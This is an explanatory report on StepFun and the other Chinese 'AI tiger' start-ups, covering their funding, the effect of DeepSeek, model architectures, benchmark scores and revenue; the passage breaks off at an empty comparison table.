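# StepFun among China's six AI tigers: its competition with Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

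## Who were the six AI tigers, and where did StepFun start?

StepFun (阶跃星辰) is a Shanghai company that trains large AI models. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded it with other former Microsoft staff in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, Chinese investors and journalists counted StepFun among the "AI tigers", known in Chinese as the "six little tigers" of large models. These were six start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion, that hoped to become China's equivalent of OpenAI. The other five were Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI. StepFun was the last of the six to get the name and had one of the two lowest valuations.

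### What a model company pays for and what it sells

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company can build many products, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts insurance claims. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, sets these numbers. The model predicts what comes next at each point in a very large body of text, and after every batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that thousands of specialised chips have to work together for weeks or months.

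*Cover Story* (Liu and Han, 2025), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, cites an industry source who put one training run at about 300 million yuan, or some $40 million. The same source thought a company had to retrain every three months to stay competitive, which comes to 1.2 billion yuan a year before salaries. MiniMax, one of the six, reported spending close to that in the filing for its Hong Kong listing, with $140.6 million, or roughly 1 billion yuan, going to computing for training in 2024. StepFun chose to specialise in models that handle images and video as well as text, which can take five or six months to train and cost even more.

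The Chinese start-ups could not simply buy the best Nvidia processors, because the United States had restricted their export to China. The leading ones trained on thousands of chips while OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were building clusters of 100,000. They used chips they owned, rented them from cloud providers, or turned to government-backed computing centres, where local subsidies kept the price down. They also learned to train models with less computing power. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, quoted in TechNode's profiles of the six, said the company trained its Yi-Lightning model on 2,000 chips in a month and a half.

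A start-up can earn some of this back through an API, a paid interface that lets other companies' software use its model, usually for a charge per unit of text. It can also run its own apps and earn money from subscriptions or advertising, or take on projects for companies and government bodies, often installing a model on the customer's own machines. Zhipu relied heavily on projects. Installations on customers' machines brought in 84.5% of its 312 million yuan of revenue in 2024. MiniMax relied on consumers. Advertising made up 47.8% of its $30.5 million of revenue, API sales and other business services 28.6%, and subscriptions and in-app purchases the rest.

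Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu came close to covering its costs. MiniMax spent 4.6 times its revenue on training, and Zhipu spent seven times its revenue on research and development. Prices also fell in 2024, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model 99% below the industry norm and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent cut their prices in response. Investors were therefore paying for the models, and a start-up needed another large funding round to train another large model. This is why people ranked these companies by valuation early on, when they had little else to rank them by.

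### From a hundred models to six companies

The field had been far more crowded a year earlier. Chinese companies, universities and institutes had launched some 130 large language models (foundation models that work on text) by July 2023, according to a consultancy's count in Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023). Sixty-four of them had appeared since January. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a senior Tencent executive spoke that September of a "war of a hundred models", and that investors were already warning of a shakeout.

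The phrase echoes the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a Communist campaign against the Japanese army in 1940, and state media used it often and with some pride, as China Media Project has documented. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained that the contest had wasted a huge amount of computing power on too many models with too few uses. Counts of the models vary. TechNode reported more than 300 by the end of 2023, while government figures from 2024 give about 200. The gap probably comes from the dozens of specialised models that companies built on top of general ones, which only some counts include.

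The name "tigers" came to refer to the companies that kept raising money, but the list took a while to settle. In 2024, the reporter Ben Jiang listed only Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax in *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'*. People in the industry contrasted these four with an older generation, the four "AI dragons" (SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu), which had made their names in facial and image recognition. In December 2024, the Washington think tank ITIF (2024) counted five tigers, adding 01.AI but not StepFun. In January 2025, Liu's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, the Chinese original of Caixin's cover story, named six survivors of the hundred-model battle, including StepFun. KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing* still used the same list in 2026.

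The label meant that private investors had valued a young company at more than $1 billion and that its main business was training foundation models. It was not an official designation or a measure of model quality.

| Company | Founder | Founded | Main product | Main backers, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and others from Tsinghua University | 2019, Beijing | GLM models, Qingyan chatbot | Alibaba, Tencent, Ant, Meituan, Xiaomi, state funds |
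| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | 2021, Shanghai | Talkie and Xingye companion apps, Hailuo video generator | Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo, IDG |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan, Ru Liyun | 2023, Beijing | Baichuan models for health care, finance and education | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, state funds |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | 2023, Beijing | Kimi chatbot | Alibaba, Tencent |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | 2023, Beijing | Yi models | Alibaba Cloud |
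| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | 2023, Shanghai | Step models | Tencent, Qiming, HongShan, Shanghai state capital |

Only four of the six tigers came out of the rush that followed ChatGPT, though Liu and Han write that all six did. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University three years before ChatGPT existed, and Yan Junjie left SenseTime to start MiniMax in December 2021.

Alibaba invested in every tiger except StepFun, and Tencent invested in at least five of the six, although both companies train competing models of their own. Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax and Tencent owned 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*.

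DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models would soon overshadow all six, is not on the list. Lockwood, in a short note on the tigers, explains that it was the research arm of a quantitative trading firm (one that trades by computer model), not an AI start-up. Because the trading firm paid for its research, DeepSeek did not have to sell shares to venture capitalists. No funding round had therefore valued it, so it was not an obvious candidate for a list of billion-dollar start-ups. It eventually took outside investors, though Fortune (2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested the most himself.

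### StepFun's first twenty months

StepFun came last, which is a little odd because it was about as old as Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI. Caixin's dates have it starting in the same month as Moonshot and a month after the other two, though TechNode puts 01.AI's founding in July 2023, which would make StepFun older than 01.AI. StepFun stayed quiet for longer than its rivals. Within 100 days of its founding, Baichuan had released two models that anyone could download, and Moonshot had the Kimi chatbot out by November 2023. StepFun launched its first models in March 2024, and TechNode notes that many people had not heard of the company before then.

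The fullest account of this period is Cheng's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?*, a 2026 profile adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. When StepFun went looking for money, much of what investors had available had gone to Light Year, a start-up by Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. StepFun turned to its founders' contacts, and the venture firms HongShan, Qiming and IDG Capital invested. Even so, it was the only one of the six to pass a $1 billion valuation in its first round. Jiang Daxin later said the company had started slowly because it wanted to gather enough capacity to build models with a trillion parameters. Founders often explain delays as preparation afterwards, but StepFun's early hiring fits his account. Before it had a product, it recruited Zhu Yibo, who had run large computing clusters at ByteDance, to build its training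 systems.

StepFun began by focusing on large models. Step-1, with about 100 billion parameters, took two months to train and worked at the first attempt, which helped StepFun raise a second round from investors including 5Y Capital, Shunwei and Lenovo's investment arm. Step-2 followed in July 2024 with a trillion parameters. A larger model can generally learn more from its training data, but it needs more chips to train and run, and Chinese companies were short of chips. Ru Liyun of Baichuan was skeptical of the approach, telling Caixin that better algorithms allowed a company to halve a model's parameters every three months with no loss of performance. If that was even roughly right, a lead in size would not last long.

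Jiang Daxin told Caixin that StepFun planned to catch up with each American advance within six months, because a release by OpenAI shows that an approach works even when OpenAI keeps the method secret. This makes sense for a company with too few chips to run many failed experiments. It also means that StepFun would stay behind richer companies for some time.

StepFun's other bet was on multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. Jiang Daxin's team planned to build, in a fixed order, separate models for each kind of data, models that combine them, a single model that can both interpret and generate images, and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings change. The team reasoned that a machine with general intelligence would have to see and hear as well as reason. Cheng calls StepFun the only one of the six to focus consistently on this. That claim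 depends heavily on the word "consistently", because Zhipu also had image and speech models, and MiniMax's Hailuo video generator was winning users abroad. Still, StepFun organised its research around the idea to an unusual degree. Several of the 11 models it released between March and December 2024 dealt with images, video or speech.

None of this made StepFun famous. In 2024 AI companies became famous by buying users through advertising, and Moonshot and ByteDance were spending up to hundreds of millions of yuan a quarter on it. Moonshot's Kimi reached 36 million monthly users within a year of its launch. MiniMax's apps averaged 19.1 million monthly users over 2024, and in June its app Talkie, which lets people chat with invented characters, was the fifth most downloaded free entertainment app in the United States. StepFun tested consumer products on a small scale and had no app with a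 comparable audience.

StepFun chose not to pay for traffic, and investors did not like it. When the company began raising its third round (its Series B) in mid-2024, they repeatedly asked why. According to Cheng, StepFun answered that more users would mean bigger losses, that their chats were of limited use for training, and that people who arrive through advertisements often leave.

MiniMax's accounts, which became public only later, support much of this. In 2024, MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion, nearly three times its revenue. Its consumer products lost money even before that spending, while its API and business services earned a gross margin of 63%. Only about 3% of its monthly users paid. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent less on promotion than a year earlier, but its average number of users still rose. Doubao likewise overtook Moonshot's Kimi within months, despite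 all of Moonshot's advertising. But by staying out, StepFun had no similarly popular product to show investors, whereas Kimi's popularity helped Moonshot raise more than $1 billion in early 2024, in a round led by Alibaba.

StepFun closed a funding round in December 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Fortera Capital, the private equity arm of a Shanghai state-owned investment group, led the round and that StepFun did not disclose the exact sum. Other accounts put it at several hundred million dollars. Tencent, Qiming and 5Y Capital also took part. Zhang (2024) reports that StepFun planned to spend the money on foundation models, multimodal and reasoning abilities, and reaching more consumers. Cheng's investors credit Step-2 and the multimodal Step-1.5V, both from July 2024, with restoring confidence. It probably also helped that Shanghai's government wanted a model company of its own,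 since four of the six tigers were based in Beijing.

Even after the new funding, StepFun was worth less than four of the other five tigers. Liu valued Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot at more than 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) each, while StepFun and 01.AI were each worth between $1 billion and $2.7 billion. StepFun also had fewer staff, with about 300 against nearly 1,000 at Zhipu and around 400 each at MiniMax and Baichuan.

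These figures may be exaggerated, since they came from private companies that were raising money. Caixin had heard, for instance, that MiniMax was earning $70 million a year from its apps alone, but the filing later showed $21.8 million from them in 2024. Still, the gap between the top four and the other two is large enough that some exaggeration wouldn't account for it, and nobody at the time seems to have disputed it.

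StepFun lacked a popular app, but it had an early start with phone makers. By the end of 2024, it was working with Oppo and Honor to put its models into their phones. ByteDance was also working with phone makers, and said Doubao was already running on more than 300 million devices.

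## How did DeepSeek's rise in 2025 change the six companies?

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. According to DeepSeek, R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks. V3 and R1 were both open-weight, so anyone could download and run them, and DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had trained the models on a tiny budget, which suggested that Chinese developers could keep improving their models even with second-rate chips.

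By the end of March, 01.AI had given up training its own models and Baichuan was concentrating on medicine. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun kept training general models, though most changed how they released or advertised those models. Parts of the retreat had begun before DeepSeek released V3, so DeepSeek was not the only cause of these changes.

### How free models hurt the companies that sold them

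A start-up can charge for a closed model only while customers can't get an equally good one for free. Once a strong open-weight model exists, customers with their own engineers can run it and pay only for the computing. Customers without engineers may still buy from the start-up, but they will expect a much lower price. An account manager at an AI company described both effects to 36Kr in 2024, in a report that KrASIA translated. Strong open models at that point included Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's V2.5. One Chinese start-up faced this problem as early as 2023, when a client cut its offer to a tenth of the original price after Meta released Llama 2.

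V3 and R1 made this much worse because they were better and far more famous. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said that demand for DeepSeek from Chinese chief executives surged in late January (The Decoder, *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*). Even Tencent, an investor in at least five of the tigers, began testing R1 in search on its messaging app, WeChat (Shanghai Daily, *In the slipstream of DeepSeek, China AI 'tigers' and 'dragons' bask*, 2025).

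API prices had already fallen a long way by then. A Reuters report carried by DW (2025) traces the price war of 2024 to V3's predecessor, V2, which DeepSeek released that May at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Alibaba's cloud business responded with price cuts of up to 97%. The effect is visible in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, of Zhipu's cloud business, which sells access to its models over the internet. That margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to 31.0% in 2023 and 3.4% in 2024, and was slightly below zero in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek did help push down API prices, but mostly through V2, before its rise in 2025.

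DeepSeek's challenge to consumer apps was newer. Its chatbot reached 35 million daily users within a few weeks, with almost no advertising. Moonshot had spent heavily for more than a year to get Kimi into the low tens of millions of users, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. Moonshot had reportedly paid about 30 yuan per user acquired through the video site Bilibili. At that price, 35 million users would have cost more than 1 billion yuan, even if they all stayed.

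The effect on funding is harder to determine. In 2024, according to KrASIA, only impressive user numbers or a big jump in model performance still attracted investors to Chinese model companies, and one investor said that a start-up would have to match o1 to excite them. DeepSeek then achieved both within weeks, without any venture capital. That gave investors an obvious reason to question paying for anyone else's pre-training. But they already had doubts. Months before R1, the investor cited by 36Kr described both sides as pessimistic about the next round. Early in 2025, another investor estimated that the richer tigers had enough cash for two or three years and the others for a little over one, according to 扬帆出海, a Chinese platform for companies expanding abroad.

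Some of the six still raised money. Zhipu announced 1 billion yuan of new funding in March 2025, as The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* reported. Part of it came from the city government of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Zhipu took in a net 2.17 billion yuan from financing in the first half of the year, up from 816 million a year earlier. DeepSeek's success probably deterred city governments less than venture funds, because the governments also wanted AI companies in their cities.

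### Did DeepSeek drive out 01.AI and Baichuan?

In mid-December 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, 01.AI laid off its whole pre-training team and the engineers who ran its training systems, according to a 36Kr report summarised by TechNode (2025). By the end of the month, both groups had job offers from Alibaba. Lee denied that he had sold the teams. In an interview on 7 January, published by KrASIA as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he said that only tech giants could afford to train super-large models and that he had been planning the change for months. He also said 01.AI would train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning, its main model of 2024.

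DeepSeek changed the rest of that plan. In January, Lee still meant to train smaller models, but by March 01.AI relied entirely on DeepSeek's models, and its 200 staff adapted them for clients in finance, gaming and law. Lee now argued that pre-training made sense only for a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as Alibaba or ByteDance. His explanation had become simpler by July 2026, when he attributed the pivot to the "DeepSeek moment", according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026).

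DeepSeek's effect on Baichuan is less clear. In early March 2025, Baichuan let its financial services team go and told the South China Morning Post that it would concentrate on its medical business. A report that it had stopped training new general-purpose models appeared on 8 March, according to DoNews' *百川智能*, a running list of news about the company. The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced these decisions. However, when Wang Xiaochuan founded Baichuan, he had spoken of devoting twenty years to medicine and the life sciences, and its head of sales, the co-founder Hong Tao, left in December 2024. Almost all the other co-founders opposed the move into medicine because it meant giving up a much larger market and could delay a listing, according to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026). DeepSeek's rise may have settled an existing disagreement about whether to focus on medicine.

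In October 2024, KrASIA reported 36Kr's finding that two of the six tigers, which it did not name, had already cut back their pre-training teams and moved their effort into applications. This is the best evidence that the retreat from pre-training began before DeepSeek's rise. One of the two earned most of its revenue from a productivity tool sold abroad. That sounds like 01.AI and its PopAi, but Lee later said such tools brought in only 20–30% of 01.AI's revenue. The other had started by selling to Chinese companies and began releasing consumer apps in mid-2024, which could describe Baichuan. Both had the same reasons that Lee gave in January, that training cost too much and models earned too little.

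The retreat from pre-training would therefore probably have happened without V3 and R1, but more slowly and at fewer companies. 01.AI seems much less likely to have built its business on a competitor's model without them, because customers had not previously been asking for any Chinese open model by name. DeepSeek also deserves most of the credit for ending the advertising race, in which Moonshot was still competing in late 2024.

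### What became of the two companies

01.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models (trains them further on a narrower task) and sells them to companies along with data-management software. About half of its business is outside China, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Its "Boss AI" product is supposed to help executives spot risks and make decisions. In June 2026 the company set up a joint venture with Kazakhstan to develop the country's AI capacity, according to *Company Overview* on 01.AI's website.

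The new business is growing, though less smoothly than Lee first suggested. He had projected revenue of 100 million yuan for the first quarter of 2025, as much as in all of 2024. Audited revenue for all of 2025 was 250 million yuan, on orders of 500 million. Lee told staff that orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, but the 2025 figures show that revenue can fall well short of orders. 01.AI is raising money ahead of a Hong Kong listing planned for 2027.

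Baichuan still develops models, but only for medicine. In June 2026 it released Baichuan-M4 with researchers from Tsinghua University. 可杨 reports in *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (2026) that the model ranked first on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. That November, Baichuan installed M4 at a supercomputing centre in Jinan for use on Shandong province's health AI platform, according to 网易智能's *百川医疗增强大模型正式接入“山东省医疗健康人工智能服务平台”* (2026).

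It is less certain who will pay. Wang hopes to charge patients through an AI family doctor app, drug companies for helping patients take their medicines properly, and hospitals for bringing in patients and keeping them in treatment. Alibaba's affiliate Ant already has a popular health assistant, and JD.com and Meituan have medical businesses too. Baichuan does have time to develop its business, since Wang said in January 2026 that it held 3 billion yuan in cash and might list in 2027, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026). But he will have to do it without his co-founders, the last of whom, Ru Liyun, had reportedly left by July 2026.

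### Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu keep training

Moonshot cut its marketing sharply in February 2025, pausing advertising on several Android channels and ending its partnerships with outside advertising platforms. It had close to 10 billion yuan in reserves, according to Pandaily, but people inside the company had concluded that it should go back to building the best possible model, even if that meant training a new one from scratch.

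Moonshot released its reasoning model Kimi K1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. K1.5 was in the same class as o1 and could also handle images, but hardly anyone noticed it. This must have helped persuade Moonshot to publish more of its research, which it soon began to do. That research included an improved optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

MiniMax moved faster on open weights. In January, shortly after DeepSeek's V3, it released the language model MiniMax-Text-01 and a companion model that could also read images, and let anyone download both. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that given another chance he "would have chosen open-source from day one". Most of MiniMax's revenue came from its apps, so releasing the weights put less of its income at risk than it would have for a company that depended on selling access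 to its models.

Zhipu had released open models since 2022, and it changed the least. It kept its installations on customers' machines, its cloud service and its consumer chatbot, and continued to develop models for text, images, video, speech and code. In the first half of 2025, its revenue rose to 191 million yuan, from 45 million a year earlier. But it spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development and 209 million on sales and marketing, which alone exceeded its revenue. It lost 2.36 billion yuan. About 430 million of that was a non-cash accounting charge on investors' shares, but Zhipu was still using up 327 million yuan in cash a month, up from 195 million in 2024.

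Installations on customers' own machines supplied 85% of Zhipu's revenue and all of its gross profit. These customers often need help adapting and maintaining the model, which a free download does not include. This gave Zhipu some protection from DeepSeek, although the gross margin on these installations also fell, from 66.0% in 2024 to 59.1%.

### StepFun turns to open models and Chinese chips

StepFun had less to undo than Moonshot because it had never paid to acquire users on a large scale. TMTPost's *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* reports that Jiang Daxin argued in early 2025 that AI products do not grow the way older internet products did, and cited DeepSeek as proof. That year, StepFun stopped promoting its role-play chat app, Maopaoya.

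In February 2025, StepFun released two open-weight models that fitted its long-standing interest in sound and video. Step-Audio holds spoken conversations. Step-Video-T2V, with 30 billion parameters, turns a written description into a clip of up to 204 frames, and Shanghai Daily called it the largest open video generator in the world. The China head of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, called it "the next DeepSeek". The comparison was generous, because a business could use DeepSeek's R1 in almost any software that handles text, whereas a generator of short clips has far fewer uses.

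StepFun's main release of the year was Step 3, a reasoning model that handles images as well as text. It published the weights on 25 July under a licence that allows commercial use. The accompanying technical report, *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (StepFun, 2025), is about the cost of decoding, the stage at which a trained model writes its answer. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch many parameters and a record of the preceding text from memory. Chips with slow memory spend much of this time waiting. StepFun designed the model together with the system that runs it, so that Step 3 would need less computing power and memory traffic.

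This made Step 3 a good fit for Chinese chips, which are generally weaker than Nvidia's. TechNode (2025) reported that, at the same time, StepFun launched an alliance with Huawei's Ascend business, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads to adapt the model to their hardware, just as Nvidia was returning to the Chinese market. InnovationAus' *Chinese AI firms form alliances to reduce US tech dependence* names Enflame as another member and says Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads were already under American sanctions.

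The chipmakers got a capable model to show customers, and StepFun got hardware partners whose sales in China did not depend on the US government. But cheaper decoding mainly helps a company serve a model it already has, and StepFun still needed a great many chips to train its next one.

### The recovery of mid-2025

Step 3 was part of a wave of releases that put four of the six tigers back in contention, according to KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring*. MiniMax began the wave in June with M1, an open reasoning model that could work with very long texts, and a new version of its Hailuo video generator. Moonshot released Kimi K2 with open weights in July, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. Baichuan and 01.AI released nothing comparable and stayed away from the big AI conference in Shanghai that July.

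Moonshot had been working on K2 since late 2024, so its comeback was not simply a response to R1. Zhipu was reacting to Moonshot as much as to DeepSeek. It had spent nearly three months training GLM-4.5, for which it switched to a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. An industry insider told 36Kr that Zhipu learned K2's details only on the day K2 was released, then hurried to improve its own model's coding and its ability to carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

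Developers adopted K2 quickly. By 28 July it was the sixth most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, while GLM-4.5 entered at twentieth on its first day. StepFun's strength was in multimodal models, which KrASIA called a "still-niche" field. Even so, the release of Step 3 helped StepFun raise a large funding round led by Shanghai state capital, and Jiang set a revenue target of 1 billion yuan for the year.

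Many employees were less confident. KrASIA, citing the job platform Maimai, reported that about 41% of staff across the six tigers had marked themselves as open to new opportunities by early July. *AI talent mobility seen in high gear* (Li, 2025) gives Maimai's July figure as 41.1%, but for employees of unnamed "top AI companies" in China, which may not be the same six. The figure also counts people who had changed a profile setting, many of whom may never have left their jobs. Still, it was nearly three times the 14.7% in the wider internet industry, and Maimai dated the turning point to February, just after R1's release.

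## How do StepFun's models and business compare with those of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax?

StepFun caught up with some of its rivals on benchmarks in the second half of 2026. Its newest model, Step 5, scored above Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes. StepFun's business is harder to compare. It reportedly earned about 500 million yuan in 2025 and, unlike its three rivals, is counting on models built into phones and cars.

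### From the Flash models to Step 5

StepFun focused on small, cheap models in the first half of 2026. Step 3.5 Flash came out on 2 February and scored 38 on the version of the index in use that March, according to Dataconomy's *Step 3.5 Flash*. Step 3.7 Flash followed at the end of May. It has 198 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.7 Flash*.

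StepFun released the much larger Step 5 Preview, built for agents, on 20 September. It accepts images as well as text and can process a million tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 pages.

Like the Flash models, Step 5 Preview is a mixture of experts, and it uses only 27 billion of its 600 billion parameters, or 4.5%, for each token. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so Step 5 Preview needs about 54 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 1.2 trillion, about 22 times as many. Anyone who runs the model still has to store all 600 billion parameters in memory, where they take up about 600 gigabytes even in the more compact of the two formats StepFun offers.

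Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly five times as many as StepFun's Step 5 Preview. According to 智东西's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026), Step 5 Preview also uses less than a third as many parameters per token as K3, which would put K3's figure above 81 billion.

StepFun made the model narrow but kept it deep, with 92 layers, about as many as K3. Each layer can combine what earlier layers computed about different parts of the text. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier's name in one document, its owner in a second and the owner's debts in a third. A shallow model may run out of layers before it has connected all three, though it can get around this by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. StepFun argues that agents need the depth because they often read long tool results without writing much in between.

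A million-token context also requires more computation, because a model normally compares each new token with every earlier one. Step 5 Preview uses only recent text in three quarters of its layers. In the rest, a selector that needs little computation groups the earlier text into blocks of eight tokens and picks 4,096 tokens to compare in full, about 0.4% of a full context. StepFun measured the selector's coverage of the relevant information at 78.06%, against 79.09% for a finer selector that needs more computation. DeepSeek had already used a similar method.

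Deep models are also hard to train because a stray value can grow as it passes from layer to layer. StepFun stored some sensitive values at higher precision and capped the most extreme 0.00004% of the corrections in each layer. These details come from StepFun's own technical blog. 每日经济新闻's *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* (2026) reported that StepFun released the Preview's weights on 15 October, the date it had promised, so outsiders can now check the design.

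The final Step 5, released on 1 December, has the same architecture. At launch, StepFun offered it only through an API and promised to release the weights but gave no date, according to *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs* (Faisal, 2026).

### Did Step 5 score worse than its preview?

Step 5 Preview scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and the final Step 5 scored 40 in December. Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

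The score of 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview* was on version 4.3 and put the model third among open-weight models. Within a day it passed Kimi K3 to rank second, according to ifanr's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026). Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, also gives K3 a score of 44, so less than a point separated the two. The ranking was also a little premature, since nobody could download the Preview's weights until October.

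On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with two new benchmarks and three revised ones. About 60% of the new index depends on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Step 5's preview scored 29 on this version, according to Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*. EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026) compares that score with the final model's 40, an improvement of 11 points.

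| Model | Company | Parameters (total / in use per token) | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | 55 | 46 |
| Step 5 | StepFun | 600 billion / 27 billion | – | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 744 billion / 40 billion | – | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 600 billion / 27 billion | 44 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion / over 81 billion | 44 | – |

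Version 5 lowered the scores of Chinese models, especially StepFun's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in October, scored 58 on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind it to 12, while Step 5 Preview went from 14 points behind to 29. The Preview may have done well in September partly because it was good at familiar public questions. It was also weak at some of the new tasks. One new task, FrontierCode, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. The final Step 5 more than doubled the Preview's score on it, according to ifanr's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026).

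Artificial Analysis has made small revisions to version 5 since October, so the gaps between Step 5 and its rivals are approximate. Step 5's 8-point lead over GLM-5.3 is probably too large for the revisions to explain. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu made this modest update by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 instead of training a new model. StepFun's lead may therefore last only until Zhipu's next full training run.

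MiniMax is the hardest of the four to place. Its M3 model scored 44 on version 4.1 in June, 7 points behind GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). That score is not comparable with the Preview's 44, which was on version 4.3.

### How cheap is it?

StepFun advertised the Preview as costing one eighth as much per task as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The September measurements support this, at $0.71 against $5.86. StepFun charged only $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, but the model wrote 160 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with a median of 90 million for comparable models.

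StepFun cut the number of tokens its model writes per task by 53% in the final version. The cost per task fell by only 36%, presumably because customers also pay for the tokens an agent reads.

StepFun's price advantage looks much smaller with Step 5. Artificial Analysis appears to list the Preview's cost at $2.35 per task, and a 36% cut would bring the final Step 5 to about $1.50. That is still far below the $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task, so it was better than Step 5 and probably cheaper. Once StepFun releases the weights, it can still appeal to customers who want to run a model on their own machines.

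Many developers tried the Preview. By 15 October it was the second most used model of the week on OpenRouter, with about 18.8 trillion tokens in seven days. At Artificial Analysis' average price of $0.54 per million tokens, that use would be worth about $10 million a week, roughly three times StepFun's expected average weekly revenue for 2026. Either the autumn went far better than expected or, more likely, much of this use was free or heavily discounted.

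### StepFun's own tests

The launch statement, StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), reports many other results, including some from two test sets that StepFun designed itself. StepCodeBench has coding tasks from 553 software projects in 33 programming languages, and FinStepBench covers financial search, company valuation and research reports. StepFun chose what earns a high score on these tests, so high scores are weak evidence that its model is better than a rival's.

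StepFun also ran several tests designed by others. One was FrontierFinance, which has 220 expert-written questions on investing and 11,543 marking criteria. StepFun reported that only GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 did better on this and two other benchmarks. These results are more informative, though StepFun still chose which ones to publish.

In two experiments, the model had 24 hours to work alone. In the first, it sped up a program on an Nvidia H100 chip to 508 trillion operations per second, against 493 trillion for Claude Opus 5. In the second, it raised a smaller model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 60%, which matched Opus 5. The competition has 30 questions, so the smaller model answered two more correctly. The experiments are decent evidence that the Preview can work on a problem for a day, but they are much too small to rank it against Opus 5.

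The commentary outlet 市象 gave the Preview a more ordinary job, searching the half-year reports of Chinese liquor companies for story ideas. In seven minutes the Preview went through 19 companies and about 41 official documents and produced nine files, leaving missing figures blank for a person to check. 市象's *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账* (2026) is very favourable to StepFun, and this was a single trial, but the task resembles the work StepFun hopes to sell.

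### What the four companies earn

The available figures cover different periods. Zhipu's and MiniMax's come from the filings for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, so they don't include growth since then. Moonshot and StepFun were still private and did not have to publish accounts.

| Company | Main customers | Revenue | Losses | Users | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
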